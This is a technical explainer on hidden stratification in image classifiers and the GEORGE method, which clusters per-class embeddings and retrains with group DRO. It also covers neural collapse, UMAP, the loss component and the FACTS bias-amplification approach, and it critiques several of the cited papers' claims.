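# Clustering Per-Class Feature Embeddings to Recover Hidden Subclasses

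## Hidden subclasses and the procedure in outline

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, which are often coarse. The label "dog" covers many breeds, and "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy on examples it has not seen before, which can be high even when the classifier fails on one of these kinds. Such failures are easy to miss because no label marks the kind. One family of methods aims to find and repair them without finer labels. These methods train an ordinary neural network, cluster its internal representations of each category's examples, treat the clusters as stand-ins for the missing labels, and train a second network to perform well on the cluster where it performs worst. GEORGE, which a group at Stanford University presented in 2020, is one such method.

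The problem got its name from medical imaging. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax in CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set as drained or not. The AUC is the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.87 for pneumothorax as a whole, 0.94 for the cases with a drain and 0.77 for the cases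 without.

In that test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the easy cases dominated the overall figure. These cases also matter least, because a drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the collapse. The network did worst on untreated patients, who had the most to gain from it because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification: a dataset contains meaningful subsets that its labels do not record, and performance differs among them. In the conference version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested for it on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in 20 classes, each with five equally common subclasses. They trained a network on the 20 class labels alone and measured its accuracy at naming the class within each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30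 points below accuracy on its class. Because some differences would appear however a class was divided, they also shuffled the subclass labels at random within each class. This reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average, so chance explains only a minor part of the gaps. When they removed 75% of the dolphins from the training images, accuracy on dolphins fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while accuracy on the marine mammal class fell only from 0.69 to 0.65.

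Rarity is one of four features that they connect with poor performance on a subset. The others are unreliable labels, subtle visual signs, and a spurious correlate, meaning a feature such as the drain that occurs with the label but isn't part of what it means. A hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. In a set of limb X-rays, readers had marked only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, and the AUC for that disease was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. These four kinds of subset are not equally good targets for a method that focuses training on the worst subset. If the subset's labels are wrong, the extra training may only make the network fit the wrong labels more closely.

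The obvious remedy is to label the subsets. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial network trained on labels for 124 findings, including chest drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, with no clinically significant drop among patients without a drain. The largest drop was among patients who were not upright for the X-ray. This was the only one of the four subgroups without a training label, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see in that position. The corresponding author works for the vendor, and the test images came from the same population as the training images, so the study is only modest evidence for the expected benefit of labeling subsets.

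Subclass labels are expensive, and somebody has to think of the subclasses first. In *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, their plain-language account of GEORGE, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) point out that most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but telling breeds apart takes knowledge and time. The subsets people think of first may also miss the ones where a classifier fails. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 study of mammography classifiers, found no significant association between missed abnormalities and race or breast density, but did find one with architectural distortion, an image feature. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats missing subgroup labels as an open problem in medical imaging, and notes that methods for improving the worst group mostly assume the labels are available.

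### Average risk and worst-subclass risk

The notation follows *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022), the current version of the GEORGE paper. There are $n$ training examples. Example $i$ has an input $x_i$ (such as an image), a class label $y_i$, and an unrecorded subclass label $z_i$. The classifier has to predict the class, which Sohoni and colleagues call the "superclass". There are $C$ subclasses, and each belongs to exactly one class, so $z_i$ determines $y_i$. A minority subclass is one that is rare within its class.

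Training needs a loss function $\ell$, which is small when the classifier $f$ gives the right class a high score. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all the examples, which is the average risk:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. To see why it can neglect a subclass, let $n_c$ be the number of training examples in subclass $c$ and let $R_c(f)$ be the average loss over those examples alone. The average risk is then a weighted mean of the subclass risks, with the subclass sizes as weights:

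$$R(f) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{n_c}{n}\, R_c(f), \qquad R_c(f) = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\, z_i = c} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A subclass with 1% of the examples has a weight of 0.01. If the classifier can lower its loss on the other 99% a little by giving that subclass up, ERM favours the exchange. The alternative is to discard the weights and minimize the maximum per-subclass risk:

$$R_{\text{robust}}(f) = \max_{1 \le c \le C} R_c(f)$$

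Now a subclass of fifty images counts for as much as one of five thousand, provided that it is the one with the highest loss. The corresponding measure of success is worst-subclass accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the true subclasses:

$$\min_{1 \le c \le C} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid z = c\right]$$

Sohoni and colleagues call it "robust accuracy". Training uses the loss instead of accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps and so gives the optimizer no useful gradient.

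An established method minimizes the maximum risk when the subclass of every training example is known. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to large neural networks under the name group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Group DRO uses the group labels only in training, and the finished classifier takes only the input. GEORGE attempts to minimize the maximum risk when the $z_i$ are missing.

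The formula assumes that the subclasses are real kinds of example. Requiring low loss on every possible subset of the data would be too strict, because one subset consists of all the examples the classifier gets wrong. Sohoni and colleagues therefore assume that each subclass has some structure of its own, which a clustering algorithm might find.

### From one trained network to another

The procedure requires no true subclass labels. It first trains a neural network on the class labels with ERM. It then passes every training example through the network and records the embedding, which is the vector of activations in the last layer before the classification layer (2,048 numbers in the ResNet-50 network that most of the GEORGE experiments use). It reduces these vectors to one or two dimensions and clusters them separately within each class, using an automatic rule to choose the number of clusters.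 Each cluster is a pseudo-subclass, and its number replaces the missing $z_i$. Finally, the procedure trains a new network of the same architecture with group DRO, using the pseudo-subclasses as the groups, to minimize the largest average loss of any cluster. It also assigns the validation examples to clusters and keeps the version of the new network with the best worst-cluster accuracy on them.

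Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an earlier, simpler form of the clustering step in their X-ray work. They applied k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, to the network's features for the test images of one class, with $k$ from 2 to 5. For each $k$ they picked the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most, and from these pairs they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. Among the pneumothoraces, 17% of the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster, so the algorithm had roughly recovered the distinction that the radiologist found by eye. On the limb X-rays, the clusters barely separated the images with metal hardware, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. They used the clusters only to find weak spots and did not change the network. GEORGE adds retraining and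 a more careful clustering procedure.

Both methods cluster within each class rather than over the whole dataset, partly because the class labels are available and every subclass lies within one class. A cluster with members from two classes therefore cannot match a subclass.

The other part concerns where an ERM network places the examples it misclassifies. ERM training pushes the embeddings of different classes apart. Suppose a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds has come to depend on the background. It will classify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, which means that the image's embedding lies on the landbird side. Clustering the whole dataset would then tend to group this image with the thousands of landbirds around it. That cluster would have a low average loss, since the correctly classified landbirds far outnumber the misplaced waterbirds, and group DRO would not correct the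 error. If the algorithm clusters the waterbirds separately, the image lies far from most of them and close to the few others misclassified for the same reason. These images may then form their own cluster, which will have a high average loss.

### The four test datasets

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image datasets, each with two classes. All four have subclass labels, which are used only to score the results. Two of the datasets are artificial to some degree, which affects how far one can generalize from them.

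Waterbirds is the work of Sagawa and colleagues. They took photographs from a collection of bird species, cut each bird out along its outline, and pasted it onto a new background: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and everything else as landbirds. In the training set 95% of the birds of each class are on their usual background and 5% on the other one. There are 4,795 training images, and the smallest subclass, waterbirds on land, has 56. The other three counts follow approximately from the 5% rule:

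| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | about 3,500 | about 180 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | about 1,060 |

A classifier that got all 56 waterbirds on land in the training set wrong and every other training image right would have an average accuracy of 98.8% and a worst-subclass accuracy of zero. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each class on each background, because accuracy measured on only a handful of waterbirds on land would be too noisy. They then reweighted the average accuracy to match the training proportions. They warn that a practitioner's validation set would normally be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning for the worst group harder.

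CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to classify whether the hair is blond. The imbalance occurs naturally. About 6% of the blond faces in the training set are male, and these 1,387 images make up less than 1% of all 162,770 training images. The four subclasses are the combinations of hair colour and sex, and the blond men are the difficult ones to classify.

U-MNIST (the U is for "undersampled") is Sohoni and colleagues' modification of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The classifier predicts whether a digit is below 5, and the ten digits are the subclasses. They removed 95% of the 8s from the training data, which leaves the 8s at 1.2% of their class. In the validation and test sets they kept all the 8s but gave each a smaller weight, again to reduce noise. Unlike the other three datasets, U-MNIST has no spurious correlate.

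The remaining set contains images of benign and malignant skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Roughly half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch beside the lesion. These all come from a single source collection, and the patch makes them easy to classify, much as the drain did for the collapsed lungs. Sohoni and colleagues write in their text that 48% of the benign images contain a patch, but their table of subclasses gives 48% as the share without one. The table is probably right. They report that 49% of the no-patch images needed a biopsy for diagnosis and that the biopsied images are 23% of the benign class, which is closer to 49% of 48% (23.5%) than to 49% of 52% (25.5%).

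The biopsied images are the more interesting subclass because clinicians could not diagnose these lesions by looking. Sohoni and colleagues score ISIC by AUC rather than accuracy. They compute it for each benign subclass against all the malignant images, so "worst-subclass" on this dataset refers only to benign subclasses.

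## Why a network trained on coarse labels can still separate subclasses

ERM training only rewards a network for separating classes. A waterbird on land and a waterbird on water have the same label, so a network could classify both correctly and still give them identical embeddings, which GEORGE could not separate by clustering. Reasons to expect different embeddings come from a statistical model of hidden subclasses, an argument from accuracy gaps, and experiments on what information remains late in training.

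### A model of hidden subclasses

In the model that Sohoni and colleagues propose, each example is generated from a list of $k$ binary attributes, $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_k)$, each either $-1$ or $+1$. Each combination of values is one subclass. The class label $Y$ is a fixed function of $Z$ that may depend on only some of the attributes. In Waterbirds, one attribute is the type of bird and another is the background, and the label depends only on the type. The attributes that don't affect the label create the hidden subclasses.

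The attributes also determine the distribution of a vector $V$ of $k$ numerical features. Given the attributes, each feature follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so the examples of one subclass form a cloud around a centre. A fixed map $g$ turns the features into the input, $X = g(V)$, which might be the pixels of a photograph. The training data contain only $X$ and $Y$.

A clustering algorithm that had $V$ could look for the clouds directly. GEORGE uses the network's embeddings instead, and Sohoni and colleagues say that this requires a network powerful enough to undo $g$, at least approximately. The Gaussian clouds make their assumption about the structure of each subclass precise, and support a theorem about how much data GEORGE needs. The clouds are an idealization, and the model by itself is not evidence that a trained network recovers anything like $V$.

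### Rarity and inherent hardness

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two causes of a gap between subclasses. One is rarity, and group DRO can close the resulting gap if the subclass labels are known.

The other is inherent hardness: some subclasses resemble another class so closely that no classifier of the given type does well on them. Sohoni and colleagues define it as the lowest worst-subclass error that any classifier in a set $\mathcal{F}$ can reach, where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function that the chosen network architecture can express:

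$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \max_{1 \le c \le C}\ \Pr\left[f(x) \ne y \mid z = c\right]$$

Suppose one subclass of benign lesions looks exactly like one subclass of malignant lesions. A classifier will call the same share of each subclass benign, so its accuracies on the two add up to 100%, and the lower one cannot exceed 50%. Other benign lesions may be easy to recognize, so a gap in accuracy remains within the benign class however the developers train the network. They can reduce it only with a more expressive architecture or more informative inputs, and either change would normally raise average accuracy too.

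GEORGE addresses only rarity. Its clustering step may well find an inherently hard subclass, but retraining then puts weight on examples that the network cannot learn to classify. The accuracy gap alone does not show whether a subclass is rare or inherently hard. Only a developer with subclass labels can run oracle group DRO to see whether the worst subclass improves. It did not improve on ISIC, so Sohoni and colleagues suspect inherent hardness there.

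### Four clouds and two classifiers

A small example shows how rarity does its damage. There are two attributes, and the label is the second one, $Y = Z_2$. The first attribute is hidden. It agrees with the label in a share $1-\alpha$ of each class and disagrees in a small share $\alpha$. The first feature has mean $4Z_1$, the second has mean $Z_1 + 3Z_2$, and both have standard deviation $\alpha$. This produces four clouds:

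| Class | Hidden attribute $Z_1$ | Centre of the cloud | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $(4, 4)$ | $1-\alpha$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $(-4, 2)$ | $\alpha$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $(-4, -4)$ | $1-\alpha$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $(4, -2)$ | $\alpha$ |

The classifier is linear. It has a weight vector $w = (w_1, w_2)$ and predicts class $+1$ when the score $w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2$ is positive. Training uses the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ for an example of class $+1$ with score $s$, and keeps the length of $w$ at or below a constant $R$. Class $-1$ is the mirror image of class $+1$, so it is enough to follow class $+1$. Its clouds are tight when $\alpha$ is small, and its average loss is then close to

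$$(1-\alpha)\log\left(1+e^{-(4w_1+4w_2)}\right) + \alpha\log\left(1+e^{-(-4w_1+2w_2)}\right)$$

As $\alpha$ shrinks, the common cloud determines nearly all of this sum. Its term is smallest when $w$ points at $(4,4)$, so the ERM solution approaches the direction $(1,1)$. In that direction the common centre scores $4+4=8$ and the rare centre scores $-4+2=-2$, so the rare cloud is on the wrong side of the boundary. Sohoni and colleagues prove that worst-subclass accuracy falls in proportion to $\alpha$, while average accuracy approaches 100%.

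Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two losses instead of their weighted sum. The best $w$ therefore gives both centres the same score and makes that score as high as possible. Setting $4w_1 + 4w_2 = -4w_1 + 2w_2$ gives $w_2 = -4w_1$, which is the direction $(-1,4)$, and both centres score 12. (Sohoni and colleagues normalize this vector by $\sqrt{5}$. The correct factor is $\sqrt{17}$, but the direction is the same.) The centre of the common cloud is now 2.9 from the boundary, compared with 5.7 under ERM, but the cloud is so tight that accuracy on it barely changes. Accuracy on every subclass approaches 100% as $\alpha$ shrinks.

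The second feature alone separates the classes perfectly, since its centres are 4 and 2 in class $+1$ and $-4$ and $-2$ in class $-1$. ERM fails because the first feature also predicts the label for all but a share $\alpha$ of the examples, and using it pushes the common clouds further from the boundary. The first feature is a spurious correlate, like the background in Waterbirds, and rarity alone would not cause the failure.

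The proof concerns the limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero, and how small $\alpha$ must be for ERM to fail depends on the bound $R$. The rare centre lies exactly on the ERM boundary when $\alpha$ is about 5% for $R = 0.5$, about 0.4% for $R = 1$ and about 0.002% for $R = 2$. Above that share, ERM classifies the rare cloud correctly without subclass labels. The example shows that ERM can fail badly on a subclass that group DRO classifies almost perfectly, but not how often this happens in a large network.

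### What an accuracy gap implies

In the example, the two clouds of class $+1$ are more than 8 units apart, so any clustering algorithm would find them if it had both features. An ERM network need not preserve both, because its prediction depends only on the score. But the score alone also separates the clouds. If $w$ has length 1 and points in the direction $(1,1)$, the common centre scores 5.7 and the rare one scores $-1.4$.

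Sohoni and colleagues turn this into a general argument. The last layer computes its prediction from the embedding alone, so if two subclasses had the same distribution of embeddings, the network would be equally accurate on both. If it is less accurate on one, a larger share of that subclass must lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the two distributions differ. A larger accuracy gap means a larger difference between the distributions.

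If a class has two subclasses of 1,000 examples each, and the network correctly classifies 90% of subclass A and 60% of subclass B, then it gets 900 examples of A and 600 of B right, and 100 of A and 400 of B wrong. A makes up 60% of the correctly classified examples, and B makes up 80% of the misclassified ones. Sorting the class by correctness therefore puts 1,300 of the 2,000 examples, or 65%, in the group where their own subclass is the majority, whereas random guessing would give 50%. If the network got all of A right and all of B wrong, sorting by correctness would recover the subclasses perfectly, whatever their sizes. For this reason, GEORGE has an option to cluster on the loss component, which is the part of the embedding perpendicular to the decision boundary.

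That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of equal sizes. If B makes up only 5% of a class of 10,000, the same accuracies produce 950 errors on A and 200 on B, so only 17% of the misclassified examples come from B. This is more than three times B's share of the class, but a cluster made of these errors would consist mostly of A.

The argument establishes almost nothing when the accuracy gap between subclasses is small. With accuracies of 90% and 88% and equal sizes, sorting by correctness assigns 51% of the examples to the right group. Subclasses with similar accuracy might lie far apart along a direction that has no effect on the prediction, or they might be thoroughly mixed. A small gap on new examples would matter little to GEORGE, because there would be little to repair. But the argument uses accuracy on the training examples, and a large network can classify all of those correctly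 while still failing on a subclass of new ones. Sorting by correctness then puts every training example in the same group. The subclasses may still differ in how far their examples lie from the decision boundary, and on some datasets Sohoni and colleagues regularize the first network heavily to widen this difference.

### Neural collapse

A more serious difficulty arises when a network keeps training after it has fitted every example. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which all the embeddings of a class contract toward their mean late in training, while the class means move to equal distances and equal angles from one another. Full collapse on a two-class task such as Waterbirds would put every training waterbird at one point and every training landbird at the opposite one, erasing the clusters that GEORGE looks for.

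The usual measure of the contraction compares two kinds of spread. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of the embeddings around their own class means, averaged over the $K$ classes, and let $\Sigma_B$ be the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The measure is

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inverse that also exists when the ordinary one does not. A value near zero means that the spread within classes is negligible next to the distance between them.

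Much of the theory uses the unconstrained features model, a simplification in which the optimizer can set each training example's embedding to any value. Collapse is the best solution in that model. But because the model leaves out the inputs, it cannot show whether they influence the embeddings. Later work includes the network in the analysis. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) claims that collapse is also globally optimal for regularized versions of these two widely used kinds of network.

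*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) accepts that collapse describes the best possible solutions for cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, when the classes are of equal size, but notes that standard training does not enforce it. Waterbirds also fails the equal-size condition, with more than three landbirds for every waterbird. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, analyse a three-layer network on actual data. They prove that the embeddings are approximately collapsed wherever the training loss and its gradient are both small, and that the remaining loss and gradient control how close the collapse is to complete. A network that stops after finitely many steps therefore keeps some variation within each class. GEORGE depends on this variation following the subclasses, but their bound limits only its size.

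Clustering an earlier layer may not avoid collapse, since *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites studies that found it in intermediate layers too. Clustering examples held out of training might avoid it, but the findings conflict. One group reported that collapse occurs only on the training set, and another reported that it extends to new examples.

### Fine structure that survives

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the remaining variation follows the subclasses. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on the five merged labels until it fitted the training set. The original ten classes served as the hidden subclasses.

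By the usual measures the network collapsed, with the embeddings gathering around five points. Yang and colleagues then computed the average squared distance between the embeddings of every two original classes. Airplanes stayed closer to other airplanes than to dogs, which shared their coarse label, even long after the training error had reached zero. Complete collapse would have made these distances equal. Early in training, the embeddings formed ten groups that reflected the images themselves, and the five labels later drew these groups together in pairs. The grouping by original class was still visible after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), while their ordinary runs lasted about 350.

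Yang and colleagues used a procedure much like GEORGE's clustering step to measure how much information about the original ten classes remained in the embeddings. Within each merged class, they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and split the result into two clusters with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on the original embeddings, using the ten clusters as labels, and tested it on new images against the true ten classes. It scored over 93%, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Splitting each merged class at random would have given about 50%. However, Yang and colleagues supplied the number of clusters, and they matched clusters to class names by choosing the assignment that scored best.

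This result covers a case that the argument from accuracy gaps does not. The two halves of each merged class had no performance gap, but their embeddings still separated because the images differed. The result also supports clustering within each class. Distances between subclasses are tiny compared with distances between classes, so an algorithm that divides the whole dataset into a few large groups would probably return the classes themselves.

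Yang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a much simpler network, and the proof suggests a mechanism. The inputs come from four Gaussian clouds of equal size with perpendicular means, two labeled $+1$ and two labeled $-1$. The network has one hidden layer with small random initial weights. By chance, about a quarter of the hidden neurons start with weights pointing toward the mean of the first $+1$ cloud and away from the mean of the second. Gradient descent strengthens the positive alignment and shrinks the negative one toward zero. These neurons end up responding to the first cloud and hardly at all to the second, although both have the same label. Two examples from the same cloud therefore get much more similar embeddings than two examples from different clouds of the same class.

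The theorem's conditions are far from ordinary practice. The input dimension must greatly exceed the cube of the number of training examples, so 100 examples would need well over a million dimensions. The theorem also covers only a limited number of steps, while the neurons' activations are still small, whereas collapse happens late in training. It therefore explains how the separation can arise, but the evidence that the separation survives collapse is experimental.

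Pairs such as airplanes and dogs are also an easy test, because they are hard to confuse. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official classes of CIFAR-100, which group related subclasses. The subclasses separated only partially. In one class of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed, while the other three subclasses were more distinct. When the researchers assigned the 100 subclasses to 20 classes at random, the subclasses separated much better. Real hidden subclasses usually belong to a natural class, like the CIFAR-100 vehicles, so the 93% figure is probably too optimistic for them. Separation should be easier when a subclass differs conspicuously from the rest of its class, such as birds shown against the wrong background.

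The two halves of each merged class had the same number of images, so the experiments do not show whether a group of 56 waterbirds would remain distinct among more than a thousand others. Recent work on class hierarchies does not settle this either. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) extends the measures of collapse to coarse categories, but it studies networks trained on the 1,000 fine classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, whereas GEORGE starts with a network trained on coarse labels and looks for finer subclasses.

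### The choice of architecture

The choice of network also affects whether the fine structure survives. Yang and colleagues found it in DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, but not in VGG, an older convolutional design. VGG's embeddings showed no distinction between the two halves of a merged class even early in training, so clustering could not have found them at an earlier stage either. They do not explain why VGG differs. They also report that some combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) left a stronger structure than others.

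Sohoni and colleagues had already seen a difference of this kind on U-MNIST. They compared two small networks on the class of digits below 5. LeNet5 is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters across the whole image. LeNet 300-100 is fully connected, so every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next. LeNet5's embeddings formed distinct clusters that matched the digits, while LeNet 300-100's embeddings separated the digits much less. Sohoni and colleagues explain this through their model, in which the network has to undo the map $g$ from features to pixels. A convolutional network is presumably better suited to do this for images.

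The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation. It consists of plots of the embeddings for a single class, with no measure of how well an algorithm would cluster them and no result for worst-subclass accuracy. The undersampled 8s belong to the other class, so the plots contain no minority subclass. The VGG result also shows that a convolutional architecture is not enough to separate subclasses. The comparison still gives a developer choosing the first network a reason to inspect the embeddings before relying on them, because an architecture that classifies well may produce embeddings with little subclass structure to cluster.

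## What is clustered: embeddings, reduced embeddings and the loss component

Subclass structure in the embeddings helps only if a clustering algorithm can find it. GEORGE clusters a shorter description of each example instead of the full embedding. This description is either two coordinates computed by UMAP or a single number, the loss component. Subclasses that coincide in the shorter description will share a cluster, even if they are far apart in the full embedding.

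### Why fewer dimensions help

Suppose a class consists of two Gaussian clouds in 2,048 dimensions. Their centres are 5 units apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The clouds barely overlap along the line that joins their centres, but distances between whole vectors hardly show this separation. The squared distance between two random members of the same cloud averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of 128. For members of different clouds, the average is only 25 higher, which is small compared with the random variation from the other 2,047 directions. Real embeddings vary mostly in far fewer directions, so they have the same problem to a lesser degree.

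Some clustering algorithms also have too many parameters to estimate in high dimensions. A Gaussian mixture model, which GEORGE uses, fits a mean and a covariance matrix to every cluster. An unrestricted covariance matrix has three separate entries in two dimensions but about 2.1 million in 2,048 dimensions, and Waterbirds has only about 1,100 waterbirds from which to estimate them.

Sohoni and colleagues reduce the embeddings because clustering runs faster in few dimensions and because they found that UMAP usually improved the results, though they give no figures for the improvement. But when they took embeddings from a network pretrained on a very large image collection, clustering the full vectors worked somewhat better.

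### How UMAP makes its map

UMAP stands for uniform manifold approximation and projection. McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced it in 2018. It first builds a graph that links each example to its nearest neighbours in the full embedding space. If $h_i$ is the embedding of example $i$ and $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, the link from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ has the weight

$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(h_i, h_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

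Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its closest neighbour, so the closest neighbour gets a weight of 1. UMAP sets the scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each example so that the weights of its links add up to a fixed total. It then combines the weights for the two directions of each link into one.

UMAP then lays out the graph by giving each example a point in a space of two dimensions, or however many the user chooses. It moves the points so that linked examples attract each other in proportion to the weight of their link, and randomly chosen pairs repel each other. Neighbours in the graph mostly remain neighbours in the final layout.

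GEORGE runs UMAP with 10 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0 in all its experiments, instead of the library's defaults of 15 and 0.1. The number of neighbours controls how local UMAP's graph is. The minimum distance controls how tightly points may pack in the map, and 0 lets them form dense clumps, which suits clustering better than visualisation. For U-MNIST and ISIC, GEORGE clusters two UMAP coordinates.

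The map mainly preserves neighbourhoods. Because every example has its own scale $\sigma_i$, a tight cloud and a loose one can come out about the same size. The gaps between clumps depend largely on the repulsion, so two clumps far apart on the map may not be very different in the embedding space. If each example has few neighbours, a continuous range of examples can also break into separate clumps, and GEORGE would then treat each clump as a subclass. Members of a group with fewer than about ten examples must link to examples outside the group and may merge with them. The 56 waterbirds on land are enough to avoid this if they are mostly each other's neighbours.

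UMAP doesn't solve the problem with distances either, because it finds neighbours in the full embedding space, where irrelevant directions can still make it link the wrong points. It also ignores the class labels and the classifier, so a large difference in pose or lighting affects the result more than a small difference that changes the prediction.

### The loss component

The loss component keeps only the part of an embedding that affects the prediction. With two classes, the last layer computes the scores $w_0^\top h + b_0$ and $w_1^\top h + b_1$ from an embedding $h$, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. The decision boundary, where the two scores are equal, is a flat surface perpendicular to $w_1 - w_0$. Moving an embedding changes the network's confidence only if it moves toward or away from this surface, and changes the predicted class only if it crosses the surface.

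For a linear layer with two outputs, the loss component is, up to a constant shift, the signed distance to the boundary:

$$u(h) = \frac{(w_1 - w_0)^\top h + b_1 - b_0}{\lVert w_1 - w_0 \rVert}$$

The cross-entropy loss depends on the embedding only through the distance $u$. For an example of class 1 it equals $\log(1 + e^{-\lVert w_1 - w_0 \rVert\, u})$, and for class 0 the sign of $u$ flips. Ranking the members of a class by $u$ is therefore the same as ranking them by loss. The distance is the better quantity to cluster, because confidently correct examples all have losses close to 0. If $w_1 - w_0$ has length 1, class 1 examples at distances 2, 4 and 6 have losses of 0.127, 0.018 and 0.002.

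GEORGE uses the loss component alone for Waterbirds and CelebA. It chooses between the loss component and UMAP by the silhouette score, which measures cluster separation without labels. Sohoni and colleagues report that on Waterbirds the loss component clearly beat UMAP on both the silhouette score and the final worst-subclass accuracy. Combining the loss component with the UMAP coordinates made performance worse. They don't explain why, but one possibility is that the scale of a UMAP coordinate is arbitrary, so the UMAP coordinates can outweigh the more informative loss component.

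Clustering one number that tracks the loss is close to sorting the examples by how wrong the first network was. Sohoni and colleagues describe the procedure as "just picking the examples that the original network got wrong", or came closer to getting wrong than others, and call its success arguably surprising. This is the same sorting by correctness as in the argument about accuracy gaps, except that the clustering algorithm decides where to divide the examples. On these two datasets, GEORGE therefore resembles Just Train Twice, a simpler method that gives the first network's errors extra weight in a second round of training.

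This signal is weak because it depends only on an image's position relative to the decision boundary. Blond men and badly lit photographs of blond women may lie at the same distance from the boundary, in which case no algorithm can separate them by $u$. A mislabelled image will also lie on the wrong side. The heuristic works when the rare subclass accounts for a large share of the errors, as can happen when a spurious correlate causes the network to misclassify nearly all of the subclass's members.

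### Training the first network to make mistakes

An ordinary network can fit every training image, which leaves no errors to sort the images by, so Sohoni and colleagues regularize the first network heavily when they use the loss component. On Waterbirds, they raise the weight decay from 0.0001 to 1.0 and lower the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001. On CelebA, they raise the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 and lower the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001. The settings come from Sagawa and colleagues, and GEORGE uses the same settings when it retrains with group DRO.

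Weight decay penalizes large weights. A rule based on the background fits about 95% of the Waterbirds training images with small weights. The network can lower its loss on the remaining 5% only by using the bird itself or by memorizing the images, and strong weight decay discourages both if they need larger weights. Many of these exceptions then stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary, which improves the clusters, according to Sohoni and colleagues.

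### Amplifying the bias before clustering

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence for this explanation. It trains its first network specifically to depend on the spurious correlate as much as possible, then clusters the examples on which this fails.

Their main test uses NICO++, a collection of photographs that they arranged into six classes (mammals, birds, plants and three kinds of vehicle) and six contexts such as rock, grass and water. Most images in each context belong to one class. In the hardest version the share is 95%, so mammals are nearly always on rock. The other combinations of class and context form 30 minority subclasses, five in each class.

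FACTS tries five weight decays from 0.001 to 2.0. For each, it takes the network at its peak training accuracy and computes the variance within each class of the probability assigned to the correct label. It then selects the weight decay with the highest average variance, which requires no subclass labels. The variance is about 0.04 if a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 95% of a class and 0.05 on the rest, and near zero if it fits every example with near certainty.

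At peak training accuracy, the network chosen in this way was 23 percentage points more accurate on the common subclasses than on the minority subclasses. The gap for an ordinary ERM network was 0.1 points, so an ordinary network's training errors can show almost none of its dependence on a correlate.

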